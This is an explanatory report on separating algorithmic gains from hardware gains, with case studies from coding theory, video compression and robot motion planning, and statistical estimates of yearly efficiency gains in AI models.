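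Mobile phones now contain chips dedicated to decoding LDPC codes, according to MIT News. *Protograph-Based Low-Density Parity-Check Hadamard Codes* (2020) lists mobile networks, Wi-Fi, satellite links and optical cables among the systems that use codes close to the limit. For long messages over this kind of channel, better codes can save almost no additional power. Most of the remaining gains must come from decoding with less energy or delay, and from improving performance on short messages.

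### Video standards that trade computation for bits

Video compression has also used cheaper computing to save bits. The H.264 standard appeared in 2003, followed by HEVC in 2013 and VVC in 2020. Each new standard was designed to deliver the same picture quality as the one before with about half as many bits, though the actual saving depends on the video and the encoder.

Much of the saving comes from giving the encoder more choices. H.264 works with blocks of up to 16 × 16 pixels, HEVC allows up to 64 × 64 and VVC up to 128 × 128, with more ways to divide each block and predict its contents. Large blocks suit a clear sky and small ones suit a face, but the encoder must try many combinations to find the one that takes the fewest bits. A good encoder skips the least promising combinations, and the number it skips largely explains the wide range of speeds in x264.

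Whether a new video standard is more efficient depends on which resource is scarce. Suppose it halves the number of bits but takes eight times as much computation to encode. It is then eight times worse when measured by video encoded per operation. A streaming company that encodes a film once and sends it to a million viewers would still save a great deal of bandwidth, while a phone making a video call might only drain its battery faster. A study that measured algorithmic progress in operations alone would show a steady decline over three generations of video standards.

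### How much the order of changes matters

The FFT shows that even a purely algorithmic gain can be hard to separate from a hardware gain. At a fixed number of samples, the two gains multiply, so their order makes no difference. But people often use a faster computer to solve a larger problem in the same time. The next table shows the largest transform that a computer could finish in one second, counting only multiplications.

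| Method | A million multiplications a second | A billion multiplications a second |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1,024 samples | 32,768 samples |
| FFT | 124,000 samples | 82 million samples |

The faster computer handles 32 times as many samples with the direct method but about 660 times as many with the FFT. On a log scale, the algorithm accounts for 42% of the total gain if it is introduced before the faster computer and 69% if it is introduced after. The split between algorithm and hardware therefore depends on the order of the improvements when gains are measured by problem size, but not when they are measured by speed.

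In video encoding, one improvement can make another less useful. Hameed and colleagues mention search methods that make motion estimation up to ten times faster by checking fewer positions. On the original processor, a tenfold speedup in motion estimation would make encoding nearly six times faster overall. Once special circuits have made motion estimation hundreds of times faster, packing the bits takes most of the remaining time, so a better search would make little difference to the total.

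LDPC codes are the opposite case, because the algorithm had almost no practical use until hardware was fast enough to run it. An engineer who measured its benefit on a real radio link in 1960 would have found none, since the receiver could not have decoded the signal fast enough. An engineer who repeated the measurement on a modern phone would attribute most of the power savings to the code. Faster chips alone would also have helped, but they could not have brought the older codes close to Shannon's limit.

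## Case studies from robotics

Total FLOP can be a poor guide to efficiency in robotics. Engineers often care more about the time per decision, the power and weight of the computer, and the hours of practice on a real machine. Time per decision matters because a robot has to react as fast as its surroundings change. A controller that adjusts a robot's balance 200 times a second has 5 milliseconds for each adjustment, and if it takes longer, it is correcting a position the robot has already left. Power and weight matter because a robot that carries its own computer also has to carry the battery that powers it. Hours of practice matter because a real robot can only practise in real time and may break something.

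### Moravec's claim about computing power

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI programs improve as quickly as researchers get faster computers. He measured computer speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). A vision program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a complex grey patch at 10 MIPS, and a road at 100 MIPS.

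Moravec's best evidence comes from a period of slow progress. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Funding had shrunk and more research groups were sharing it, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In the effective-compute identity, computation per dollar rose while the dollars spent on each program fell. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that robots then began to do things that had seemed impossible, such as driving long distances fast.

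Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed instead that existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. The timing fits Moravec's view better, but it isn't a controlled test, because the programs changed too. Moravec notes that programs that learned from examples began to replace hand-written ones at around 100 MIPS. Faster computers made better algorithms usable, as they did for LDPC codes, and we can't tell from a timeline how far those algorithms would have got on a slower machine. Chess gives a reason to be cautious about such timelines. Moravec rated Deep Blue's chess circuits as equal to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, but Hippke later estimated that a modern engine plays as well on an ordinary processor from 1994.

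Moravec also estimated that matching a human brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed 40 times that, if each 8-bit operation is generously counted as an instruction. Moravec's estimate also assumed very efficient programs. Still, robots using modern GPUs have trouble grasping objects reliably, so raw speed has not been enough.

### Motion planning on a custom circuit

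Motion planning is the problem of moving a robot from one pose to another without hitting anything. A six-joint arm's pose consists of six angles, so the planner has to search a six-dimensional space. It must also check whether each movement it considers would make any part of the arm hit an obstacle, and these checks can take 99% of the running time. Factories have usually avoided the problem by putting every object in exactly the same place each time. IEEE Spectrum's *Motion-Planning Chip Speeds Robots* quotes Dinesh Manocha, who worked on planning with GPUs, as saying that industrial robots of the time didn't use motion planners.

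In 2016 Murray, Floyd-Jones and colleagues, in *Robot Motion Planning on a Chip*, moved most of the collision checking to the design stage. They built a roadmap, a network of poses connected by simple movements, and used 10,000 simulated tasks to find the thousand or so movements that mattered most. They divided the space above a table into 32 × 32 × 32 boxes, worked out which boxes the arm passes through in each movement, and turned each movement's list of boxes into a small circuit on an FPGA.

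While the robot works, cameras show which boxes contain obstacles, and a computer sends those boxes to the FPGA one at a time. All the circuits check each box at the same time, so checking 1,000 movements takes no longer than checking one. The computer then rules out the blocked movements and searches the rest of the network for the best route.

A companion paper by the same team, *The Microarchitecture of a Real-Time Robot Motion Planning Accelerator*, helps separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the chip. The team also ran the precomputed method on a CPU and a GPU:

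| Method | Time per plan (microseconds) | Gain over the ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roadmap planner on a CPU | 815,000 | – |
| Precomputed collisions on a CPU | 10,000 | 82× |
| Precomputed collisions on a GPU | 1,600 | 510× |
| Precomputed collisions on the FPGA | 650 | 1,250× |

Precomputation therefore gave a factor of 82 and the move from CPU to FPGA a factor of 15, so the algorithm accounts for 62% of the speedup on a log scale. But this split assumes that the algorithm changed before the hardware. The team had originally tried to speed up the standard collision test, which checks whether two triangles intersect. Each test needs 114 multiplications, and planning can require millions of tests, but at most a few tens of circuits for this test fitted on the FPGA. The FPGA was of little use with the old algorithm, so most of its factor of 15 depends on having the new one.

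The collision checks ran almost 600 times faster on the FPGA than on the CPU, taking 16 microseconds instead of 9,550. Planning as a whole became only 15 times faster because the route search still ran on a CPU and communication with the FPGA took time. A later dissertation, *Accelerated Motion Planning Through Hardware/Software Co-Design* (Murray, 2019), reported more flexible accelerators that brought the total planning time below 3 microseconds.

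These times exclude preparation, in which computing the collisions took about 45 minutes and choosing the movements took several hours. The original circuits also fit only one robot, and they may no longer be accurate if the arm bends or picks up an object much larger than its gripper. For tasks similar to those used in the design, the roadmap contained a solution more than 98% of the time. In the remaining cases, the robot would have to use slower software.

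### Motion planning on a GPU and on an ordinary CPU

*cuRobo* (Sundaralingam, Hari et al., 2023) used a GPU, which is easier to reprogram than an FPGA. The software first finds joint angles that put the gripper in the right place without a collision. It generates many rough trajectories to those angles and improves them all in parallel, penalising collisions and jerky motion. Then it adjusts the timing to the joints' limits and improves the trajectory again.

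On 2,600 planning problems, cuRobo took 50 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090. Tesseract, an existing planning package, took 2.95 seconds on the same computer's CPU, so cuRobo was about 60 times faster. Planning time fell tenfold when cuRobo recorded its sequence of GPU operations once and replayed it, instead of starting thousands of small operations from Python each time. That gain required neither a better planning method nor a faster chip, and without it cuRobo would have been only about six times faster than Tesseract.

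To outperform CPUs, GPUs need to run many calculations at once. cuRobo, which runs on a GPU, took 2.7 milliseconds to find the joint angles for a single gripper position, three times as long as a standard CPU program. For 1,000 positions at once, cuRobo was 23 times faster than the CPU program.

In *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning*, Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki (2023) achieved much shorter times on a single CPU core. Their program, VAMP, uses a standard type of planner that tries random short movements until they connect the start to the goal. To check a movement, the planner tests a series of poses along it. VAMP uses SIMD instructions to test eight poses at once, spaced evenly along the whole movement. If the arm would hit a shelf halfway, the first batch will probably reveal the collision, and the planner can skip the rest. VAMP also replaces the detailed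 shape of the arm with a set of spheres and generates streamlined code for each type of robot.

VAMP planned motions for a seven-joint arm in a median of 40 microseconds and a mean of 100 microseconds. Two common software packages averaged 23.5 and 58.5 milliseconds on the same CPU with equivalent planning algorithms. Thomason and colleagues attribute the difference to SIMD, but testing eight poses at once can increase throughput at most eightfold. VAMP was about 235 times as fast as even the faster package, so a further factor of about 30 must have come from the spheres, the streamlined code and the better order of the tests. *Multi-Robot Motions in Milliseconds* (2026), which extends the method to several robots, confirms that the simplified shapes contributed to the speed-up.

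### Why the speed-ups are not comparable

| Planner | Main result | Ordinary software in the same study | Reported gain | Low-power result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA planner | 0.65 ms | about 800 ms | about 1,200× | same result; FPGA board peaks at 15 W |
| cuRobo on an RTX 4090 | 50 ms | 2,950 ms | 60× | 480 ms with a 15 W limit |
| VAMP on one CPU core | 0.10 ms | 23.5–58.5 ms | 235–585× | 0.70 ms on a computer using up to 7 W |

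The FPGA planner has the largest gain in the table, but VAMP has the shortest time. The ordinary software in Murray and colleagues' test took about 800 milliseconds, while one of the packages in the VAMP test took 23.5 milliseconds, 34 times faster. The two studies used different robots, obstacles and computers, so a higher multiple may only reflect a slower starting point.

The planners also produce different results. VAMP finds a path between two known sets of joint angles, and the FPGA planner finds one through a network prepared in advance. cuRobo also works out the final joint angles, and it returns a smooth trajectory with a speed for every moment. None of these times include turning camera images into a map of obstacles.

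The power figures are also hard to compare. Murray and colleagues measured up to 15 watts for the FPGA board, without the CPU that searches for the route, and compared this with a GPU's rated limit of 225 watts rather than its measured power. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots, cuRobo took 0.22 seconds per plan with a 60-watt limit and 0.48 seconds with a 15-watt limit. If the computer used all the power allowed, each plan would have taken about 13 joules at the higher setting and 7 at the lower one, making the slower setting almost twice as energy-efficient.

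Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield (2026) made a more direct comparison in *cuRoboV2-Fast*, testing cuRobo's latest successor against the original cuRobo and VAMP on the same problems, with the arm carrying 3 kilograms. They gave cuRobo and VAMP an extra program that adjusts the timing of a path to stay within the motors' limits. Even with this step, VAMP was 1.7 times faster than the new GPU planner, although VAMP's time excluded finding the final joint angles and it failed more often. A CPU can therefore beat a much larger GPU at this kind of irregular search, partly because it avoids the delay of sending work to the GPU.

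The study also reports enough to fill in a swap test with two programs and two computers:

| Mean planning time | Jetson AGX Orin | RTX 5090 | Gain from the larger chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cuRobo with added timing | 153 ms | 44 ms | 3.5× |
| cuRoboV2-Fast | 26 ms | 4.4 ms | 5.9× |
| Gain from the new software | 5.9× | 10× | – |

The new software on the Jetson was faster than the old software on the RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card. Changing both the software and the chip made planning about 35 times faster. On a log scale, software accounts for 50% of that speedup if it changes first and 65% if the chip changes first. However, the chips differ mainly in size and power, so this table shows the benefit of a bigger chip more than the benefit of hardware progress.

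Part of the software gain was algorithmic. The new planner describes each trajectory with a smooth curve controlled by a few points, which reduced the rounds of improvement it needed from 300 to 75. On the RTX 5090, each round was also about 1.5 times faster than in the original cuRobo. On the Jetson, each round took longer than before because the new planner also calculates the forces on the joints, but planning was still faster overall because it needed fewer rounds.

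Faster planning may no longer help these robots much. In real tests of picking up and dropping objects, a cycle took 5.93 seconds on average, and planning accounted for only 1% of it. Moving the arm took 3.75 seconds and operating the gripper 1.53. The cycle was still 35% shorter than with the previous version of cuRobo, mainly because the new planner found faster movements. Measurements of computing time alone would not have shown this benefit.

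### Learning to walk

Engineers can also let a robot learn movements by reinforcement learning instead of planning each one, rewarding it for moving forward without falling. This takes a lot of practice, either in a simulator or on a real robot.

*Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk et al., 2021) ran both the physics simulation and the neural network training on one GPU. Earlier systems usually simulated the robot on CPUs and kept copying data to and from the GPU. Eliminating this copying and simulating many robots in parallel made training 100 to 1,000 times faster. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) used this simulator to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in twenty. Seo et al. (2025) reported training humanoid robots to walk in 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090.

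These times are short because the GPU runs many simulated robots at once. If 4,000 of them practised at normal speed for twenty minutes, they would collect 1,333 hours of experience, or almost eight weeks. Training may take no fewer FLOP than before.

Other researchers reduced the amount of practice a robot needs. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu and colleagues taught a real four-legged robot to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about one hour. The robot learned a model that predicts the results of its actions, and it trained largely on the model's predictions. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), Smith, Kostrikov and Levine taught a robot to walk in only 20 minutes, using existing learning algorithms and a carefully tuned controller.

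Rudin and colleagues got their twenty-minute result by using a chip that could run thousands of simulations, which reduced computing time, while Smith and colleagues got theirs by learning more from each step of practice, which reduced the practice needed on a real robot. Simulation is the obvious choice for walking, because engineers can model a robot's legs and the ground fairly well. For tasks that are hard to simulate, such as handling cloth or food, methods that need less practice may be more useful even if they take more FLOP per step.

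### Computers for very small drones

A very small drone can't carry a GPU, so its designers have to fit the whole calculation into milliwatts of power or a few hundred kilobytes of memory. They have done this with specialised chips and with better algorithms for ordinary chips.

Navion is an ASIC that works out a drone's position from camera images and motion sensors. Suleiman and colleagues (2018) reported that it used 2 milliwatts on average while processing 20 pairs of images a second. They cut the memory requirement about fourfold by compressing the data and skipping empty parts of the calculation. Everything then fitted on the chip, which avoided the high energy use of main memory. As with the FPGA planner, the saving required both a new circuit and an algorithm adapted to it.

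*Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (Paredes-Vallés et al., 2024) describes a drone controlled by Intel's Loihi, a neuromorphic chip whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses, somewhat as nerve cells do. The drone's camera reports only changes in brightness, so the network on the chip has little to do when nothing moves. The network controlled the drone 200 times a second and used just 7–12 milliwatts more than the idle chip. But the idle chip used 0.94 watts, about 99% of the total. The energy used per decision is therefore roughly 100 times higher if it includes the energy needed to keep the chip on.

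TinyMPC, by Nguyen and colleagues (2023), speeds up model-predictive control without changing the hardware. In this method, a computer repeatedly predicts the robot's next movements and chooses the motor commands that best follow the intended path. Much of the heavy arithmetic is the same every time, so TinyMPC does it once in advance and stores the result. The remaining steps are simple enough for a microcontroller, a small processor of the kind found in household appliances. In tests, TinyMPC was almost ten times faster than a leading general-purpose solver, and it let a 27-gram drone avoid moving obstacles. Since the microcontroller stayed the same, nearly all of this gain is algorithmic, although it depends on the problem keeping the same structure from one moment to the next.

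### Vision-language-action models on board

Some recent robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) analyses π0, a widely used VLA model. π0 has 400 million weights for vision, 2 billion for language and 300 million for generating the actions, which it refines over several rounds.

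The action part of π0 is the smallest, but it can still take a lot of time to run. For each byte read from memory, the language part does about 543 operations, while the action part does only 54. On many chips, the action part will therefore spend much of its time waiting for data, as several networks did on Google's first TPU. A data centre can reduce this problem by reading the weights once and using them for many customers' requests, but a single robot has only its own request to process.

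The number of weights in a model is a poor predictor of its speed. In tests on small computers suitable for robots, *VLA-HWBench* (2026) found that the number of weights explained at most 15% of the variation in response time between models. The number of rounds needed to generate an action mattered more. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) reports that each stage may be limited by the GPU's arithmetic speed, its memory speed or the CPU that sends it work.

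There is therefore no general way to split the gains between the model, the software and the chip. A hypothetical robot needs 40 milliseconds to process images and text, then ten action rounds of 6 milliseconds each, or 100 milliseconds in total. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed but the same memory speed might halve only the first stage, making the whole process 1.25 times faster. A new model that needs two action rounds instead of ten would make it 1.9 times faster on the old chip. With both changes, the total falls to 32 milliseconds. The new chip's contribution rises from a factor of 1.25 to 1.6 because the first stage takes most of the time once there are fewer action rounds.

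Redesigning the model can save a lot of time and memory. *TurboVLA* (2026) presents a model that runs 32 times a second on an RTX 4090 and uses less than 1 gigabyte of graphics memory. But the RTX 4090 is a desktop card that is too large and uses too much power for many robots. The timing also leaves out preparing the images and transferring them to the GPU, which would add to the delay on a real robot.

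A higher rate also doesn't guarantee better performance. Most of these models produce a batch of actions at a time, so a robot can carry out one batch while the model calculates the next. This saves time, but the robot acts on older images. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) tested four models in 43,200 trials and found that missing the deadline for an action reduced the robot's success rate. When calculation overlapped with movement, no single setting was best for accuracy, speed and energy.

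## Statistical studies of published AI models

Engineers can time an old motion planner on a new chip, but retraining old AI models at today's scale would cost too much, so most estimates of algorithmic progress in AI come from models that developers have already published. Researchers need each model's release date, training compute and performance. Developers often keep the compute secret, and performance is hard to compare over many years because each test soon becomes too easy.

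Researchers use such data in two main ways. One is to fix a score, find the models that reached it with successively less compute, and measure how fast the requirement fell. The other is to fit an equation that predicts performance from compute and release date, then calculate how much extra compute would improve performance as much as a release date one year later. The fixed-score method makes fewer assumptions, but it uses only the few models that set a new record for efficiency. The fitted equation uses all the models, but it can give a wrong answer if its form is wrong.

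### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which included the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. They trained the networks, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOP each one used before it reached that accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7× a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

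The result is sensitive to details of the training. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' corrections shrink smoothly during training instead of in sudden steps. This barely affected final accuracy, but it often made the networks two to four times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's level.

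Progress was faster on some other tasks. The Transformer matched a translation program from three years earlier while using 61 times less compute. In the board game Go, the compute needed to reach the same level of play fell eightfold within about a year, though a single research group produced that gain.

The method also can't measure the progress that first made a result possible. Hernandez and Brown guess that an older game-playing program might have needed a thousand times more compute, or even more, to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional. Nobody trained the older program at that scale, so the saving can't be measured. They therefore consider 44-fold an underestimate of the progress in image classification.

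Studies differ on how much the chosen accuracy score (getting the label right on the first guess) affects the halving time. Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same halving time, 17 months, at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50. But in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated halving times from a fitted model and found that the times fell sharply near the best accuracy of the day.

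| Accuracy to match | Halving time (months) | Equivalent gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9× |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

The last figure can't be taken literally. An old method may need a huge amount of compute to reach 88%, or may never reach it, and in either case almost any newer method will seem to save an enormous amount. Tests of optimisation software have the same problem when the old solver never finishes.

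### Fitting image accuracy to compute and date

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated progress without choosing a target score. They extended a collection of 124 image classifiers and fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data. Each grows with the actual amount used and with the release date. In their fit, one year adds 0.159 to the logarithm of effective compute, while multiplying actual compute by 2.72 adds 0.154. A year of progress was therefore worth slightly more than 2.72 times as much compute.

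"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" repeated its fit on resampled data and estimated that the compute required to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That interval corresponds to efficiency gains of 1.4× to 8× a year. It includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months, so the two estimates are compatible.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes roughly 45% of progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. These figures are averages over comparisons that vary a lot, as the split between AlexNet and its successors showed. In most comparisons, algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute in the later ones.

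### The time-adjusted scaling law for language models

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in 2024. They had usable data on about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on standard collections of text, and kept at most three from any paper in the main analysis. They began with a known scaling law for the loss L of a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

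**L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

E is the error that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited training text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researcher estimates.

To measure algorithmic progress, they let both of the avoidable errors shrink with time, even if N and D stay the same. Writing Y for the release date and Y₀ for a starting date, the law becomes

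**L = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))**

The new constants a and b are the rates at which the two errors fall each year. If b is large compared with β, a year's progress reduces error as much as adding a lot more text would. Progress is equivalent to doubling the text every (β ÷ b) × ln 2 years, and the same formula with α and a gives the doubling time for model size.

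Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so the growth rates of efficiency gains in weights and tokens add. If better methods double the value of each weight every 24 months and the value of each token every 12 months, then over 24 months they have the same effect as 2 × 4 = 8 times as much compute. That is three doublings, or one every 8 months.

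Ho and colleagues also found that the required compute halves about every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly 3× a year, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time. Their preferred version of the equation gave a doubling time for efficiency of 6.1 months, while combining many versions gave 7.5. An early version of the paper, quoted in a comment on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, gave a narrower interval of 5 to 14 months, at the 95% level.

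The Transformer accounts for a large part of the gain. Ho and colleagues estimated that replacing earlier designs with it improved performance as much as using 9.6 times more compute (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), which equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. In their equation, this advantage is almost the same at very different scales, but training experiments suggest that it depends heavily on scale.

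Algorithms' share of the improvement between pairs of models shrank over time, as measured by the Shapley values. Algorithms account for 44% of the improvement between a language model from 2012 and an LSTM from 2016, but 5% between an early Transformer and OpenAI's GPT-2, a year later. Ho and colleagues think the share fell because developers began to spend much more on compute, rather than because algorithmic progress slowed. When they split the data at 2018, algorithmic progress was no slower afterwards.

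The estimate of a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023 is an extrapolation. The data don't show a gain of even 10,000-fold, and Ho and colleagues say their work isn't good evidence that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a giant one.

Newer models are usually bigger too. If every model from 2022 had a better design and used more compute than every model from 2018, the data could not show which change had helped. The real data are less extreme, but compute and date still rise together closely enough to make it uncertain how much design and compute each contributed. The preferred equation explains about 91% of the variation in models it was not fitted to, but several equations that model progress differently do nearly as well, so a good fit doesn't remove this uncertainty.

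### Better methods and the choice of budget

The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) mainly challenges this assumption, because developers choose their budgets partly based on how good their methods are.

A researcher who can't observe laboratories' methods will overestimate the effect of compute if the laboratories with more compute also have better methods. For example, a richer laboratory might use ten times as much compute as another in the same year, which lowers its loss by 5%, and also have better methods, which lower it by another 5%. The researcher would see a loss about 10% lower and attribute the whole difference to compute. In a comparison of different years, growth in compute would then seem to explain most of the improvement, and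 the researcher would attribute too little of it to algorithms.

The bias can also go the other way. A laboratory with excellent methods may release the best product without a huge budget, while a rival makes up for worse methods with more compute. Compute then looks less useful than it is, and the study overestimates the contribution of algorithms.

Whitfill used a simulation to gauge the size of the effect. It took the dates and amounts of training text from the 2024 study, assumed a true rate of progress of 45% a year, and left out model size for simplicity. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when the hidden quality of a developer's methods had a correlation of 0.5 with the amount of text, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

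Controlled experiments offer some evidence about which direction is right. They hold the algorithm fixed and put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' 2024 fit gives about 0.04. If the experiments are correct, the 2024 study greatly underestimates the value of more text, and its growth rate for algorithms could be about nine times too high. Correcting for this would reduce the headline figure from 3× a year to about 1.13×, which is slower than chips have improved.

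That seems too harsh, and Whitfill calls it a first pass. The two values of β may differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their data. Still, a gap this large means the equation doesn't describe the effect of training text very well, and the stated interval doesn't account for this kind of error. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set the compute or the algorithm themselves, or data in which the compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the methods.

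### A common scale for 38 benchmarks

A newer study partly deals with this objection. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first built a measure of performance that lasts longer than any single test. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and fitted

**score = σ(s × (C − D))**

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, s is a constant for each benchmark and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% if its capability equals the difficulty. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can place a model from 2023 and one from 2025 on the same scale even if they have no test in common. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

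They then related capability to training compute F:

**C = k × ln F + b**

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k using only models from the same family, which one developer had trained with the same methods at different sizes. Differences within a family should come from compute alone, so hidden differences in method can't distort k in the way Whitfill describes.

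The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. To get the same rise from compute, a developer would have to increase ln F by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77, which means using about six times as much compute, so the central estimate is 6× a year.

Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The first two give 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×, because its larger models gained less from their extra compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why it was different. They also reported the results of several other choices:

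| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from three Llama families (main estimate) | 6× | 1–50× |
| Same, looking at the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9× | 3–40× |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| k from all models, most efficient models | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
| Least compute at a fixed capability | 10× | 2–400× |
| One regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× |

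The estimates that take k from all models have the narrowest ranges, but they are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a regression across all models attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. Adding the release date to the regression raises the estimate to 20×. The spread between these rows is a better guide to the uncertainty than the range in any one row.

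The main estimate also assumes that k is the same for every developer and never changes. If new methods make compute itself more useful, progress has no single yearly rate, because the saving depends on the scale at which someone measures it.

### Catch-up progress since 2023

Applying the fixed-score method to recent models gives much higher figures. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index of benchmark scores. For each of several scores, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to them. The median gain was 16× a year, while an average weighted by Scher's judgement of the data was about 60×.

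Scher calls this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone has first reached it. The rate at which better methods advance the best models is separate and may be lower, because followers know that the goal is possible, can read about some of the methods, and can train on the leader's outputs.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how fast catch-up can be. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the benchmarks with about one-eleventh of the training compute. Over a full year, that pace would give an efficiency gain of roughly 46×.

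The fixed-score method can also give absurd results with so few models. Epoch AI points out that at one score, Scher's line implies a gain of 30,000× a year. Similarly, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched its performance with about a fifth of the compute. If that happened every month, the yearly gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million×. But the gap arose because one company used more compute than another for a similar result, not because algorithms improved fivefold in a month.

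A critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B drove the results of Scher's whole analysis. Many people believe that both models made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, and almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the middle result stayed at 16×, while the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. The critic accepted that the claim about the two models was wrong but still thought the drop in the average was large, and so preferred the middle result.

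Other problems are harder to test. Developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, or the questions may have leaked into the training text. Many recent models also do a long calculation before they answer, which saves training compute but takes more compute each time someone uses them. Because the method always picks the model with the lowest compute, a single underestimate can determine the estimated trend. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200× a year because of errors in the compute database.

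The two sides ended up with fairly similar estimates. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, and predicted a 13-fold fall over the next year at one score, compared with Scher's prediction of a 20-fold fall. MIRI gives Scher's overall expectation as 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The middle result of 16× seems much safer to rely on than the 60× in the title.

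### Distillation and the cost of the larger model

Distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a large one (the teacher), could explain part of these fast rates. At each point in a text, the teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word. This gives the student more information than the text alone, which shows only the word that actually came next. A developer can also use the teacher to write new training text, one kind of synthetic data.

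Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of the text model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer weights and took 3% as much compute to train. A study that left out the compute used to train BERT would record an efficiency gain of about 33-fold.

The size of that gain depends on whether a developer also has to train the teacher. Suppose training the teacher takes 100 units of compute and training the student takes 3. A newcomer who can use an existing teacher for free needs only 3 units, a 33-fold saving. A developer who has to train both needs 103, slightly more than for the teacher alone. If ten developers split the compute for one teacher equally, each uses 13 units, a saving of about 8-fold.

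Scher kept distilled models in the data. That is reasonable for estimating catch-up progress, since followers can learn from existing models unless the owners prevent it. It would be misleading in an estimate of how fast the best models improve, because the leading developer has no better model to learn from. Ho, Denain and colleagues removed distilled models from their main analysis for this reason.

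Including distilled models made surprisingly little difference, lowering the estimate from 6× a year to about 5×. This might mean that distillation explains only a small part of the measured progress. But developers often don't disclose whether they used it, so both estimates probably included some distilled models. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, thinks even OpenAI's o3, one of the most capable models of its time, may have learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5.

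### A survey of the estimates

Ho's 2026 survey of the evidence, written for Epoch AI, also covers *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which models how the length of tasks AI can complete depends on training compute and algorithms. The next table compares Ho's figures with those from the two earlier studies of image classifiers, with all rates converted to gains per year.

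| Source | Central estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5× | 1.4–10× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), language | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, task length | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), many benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
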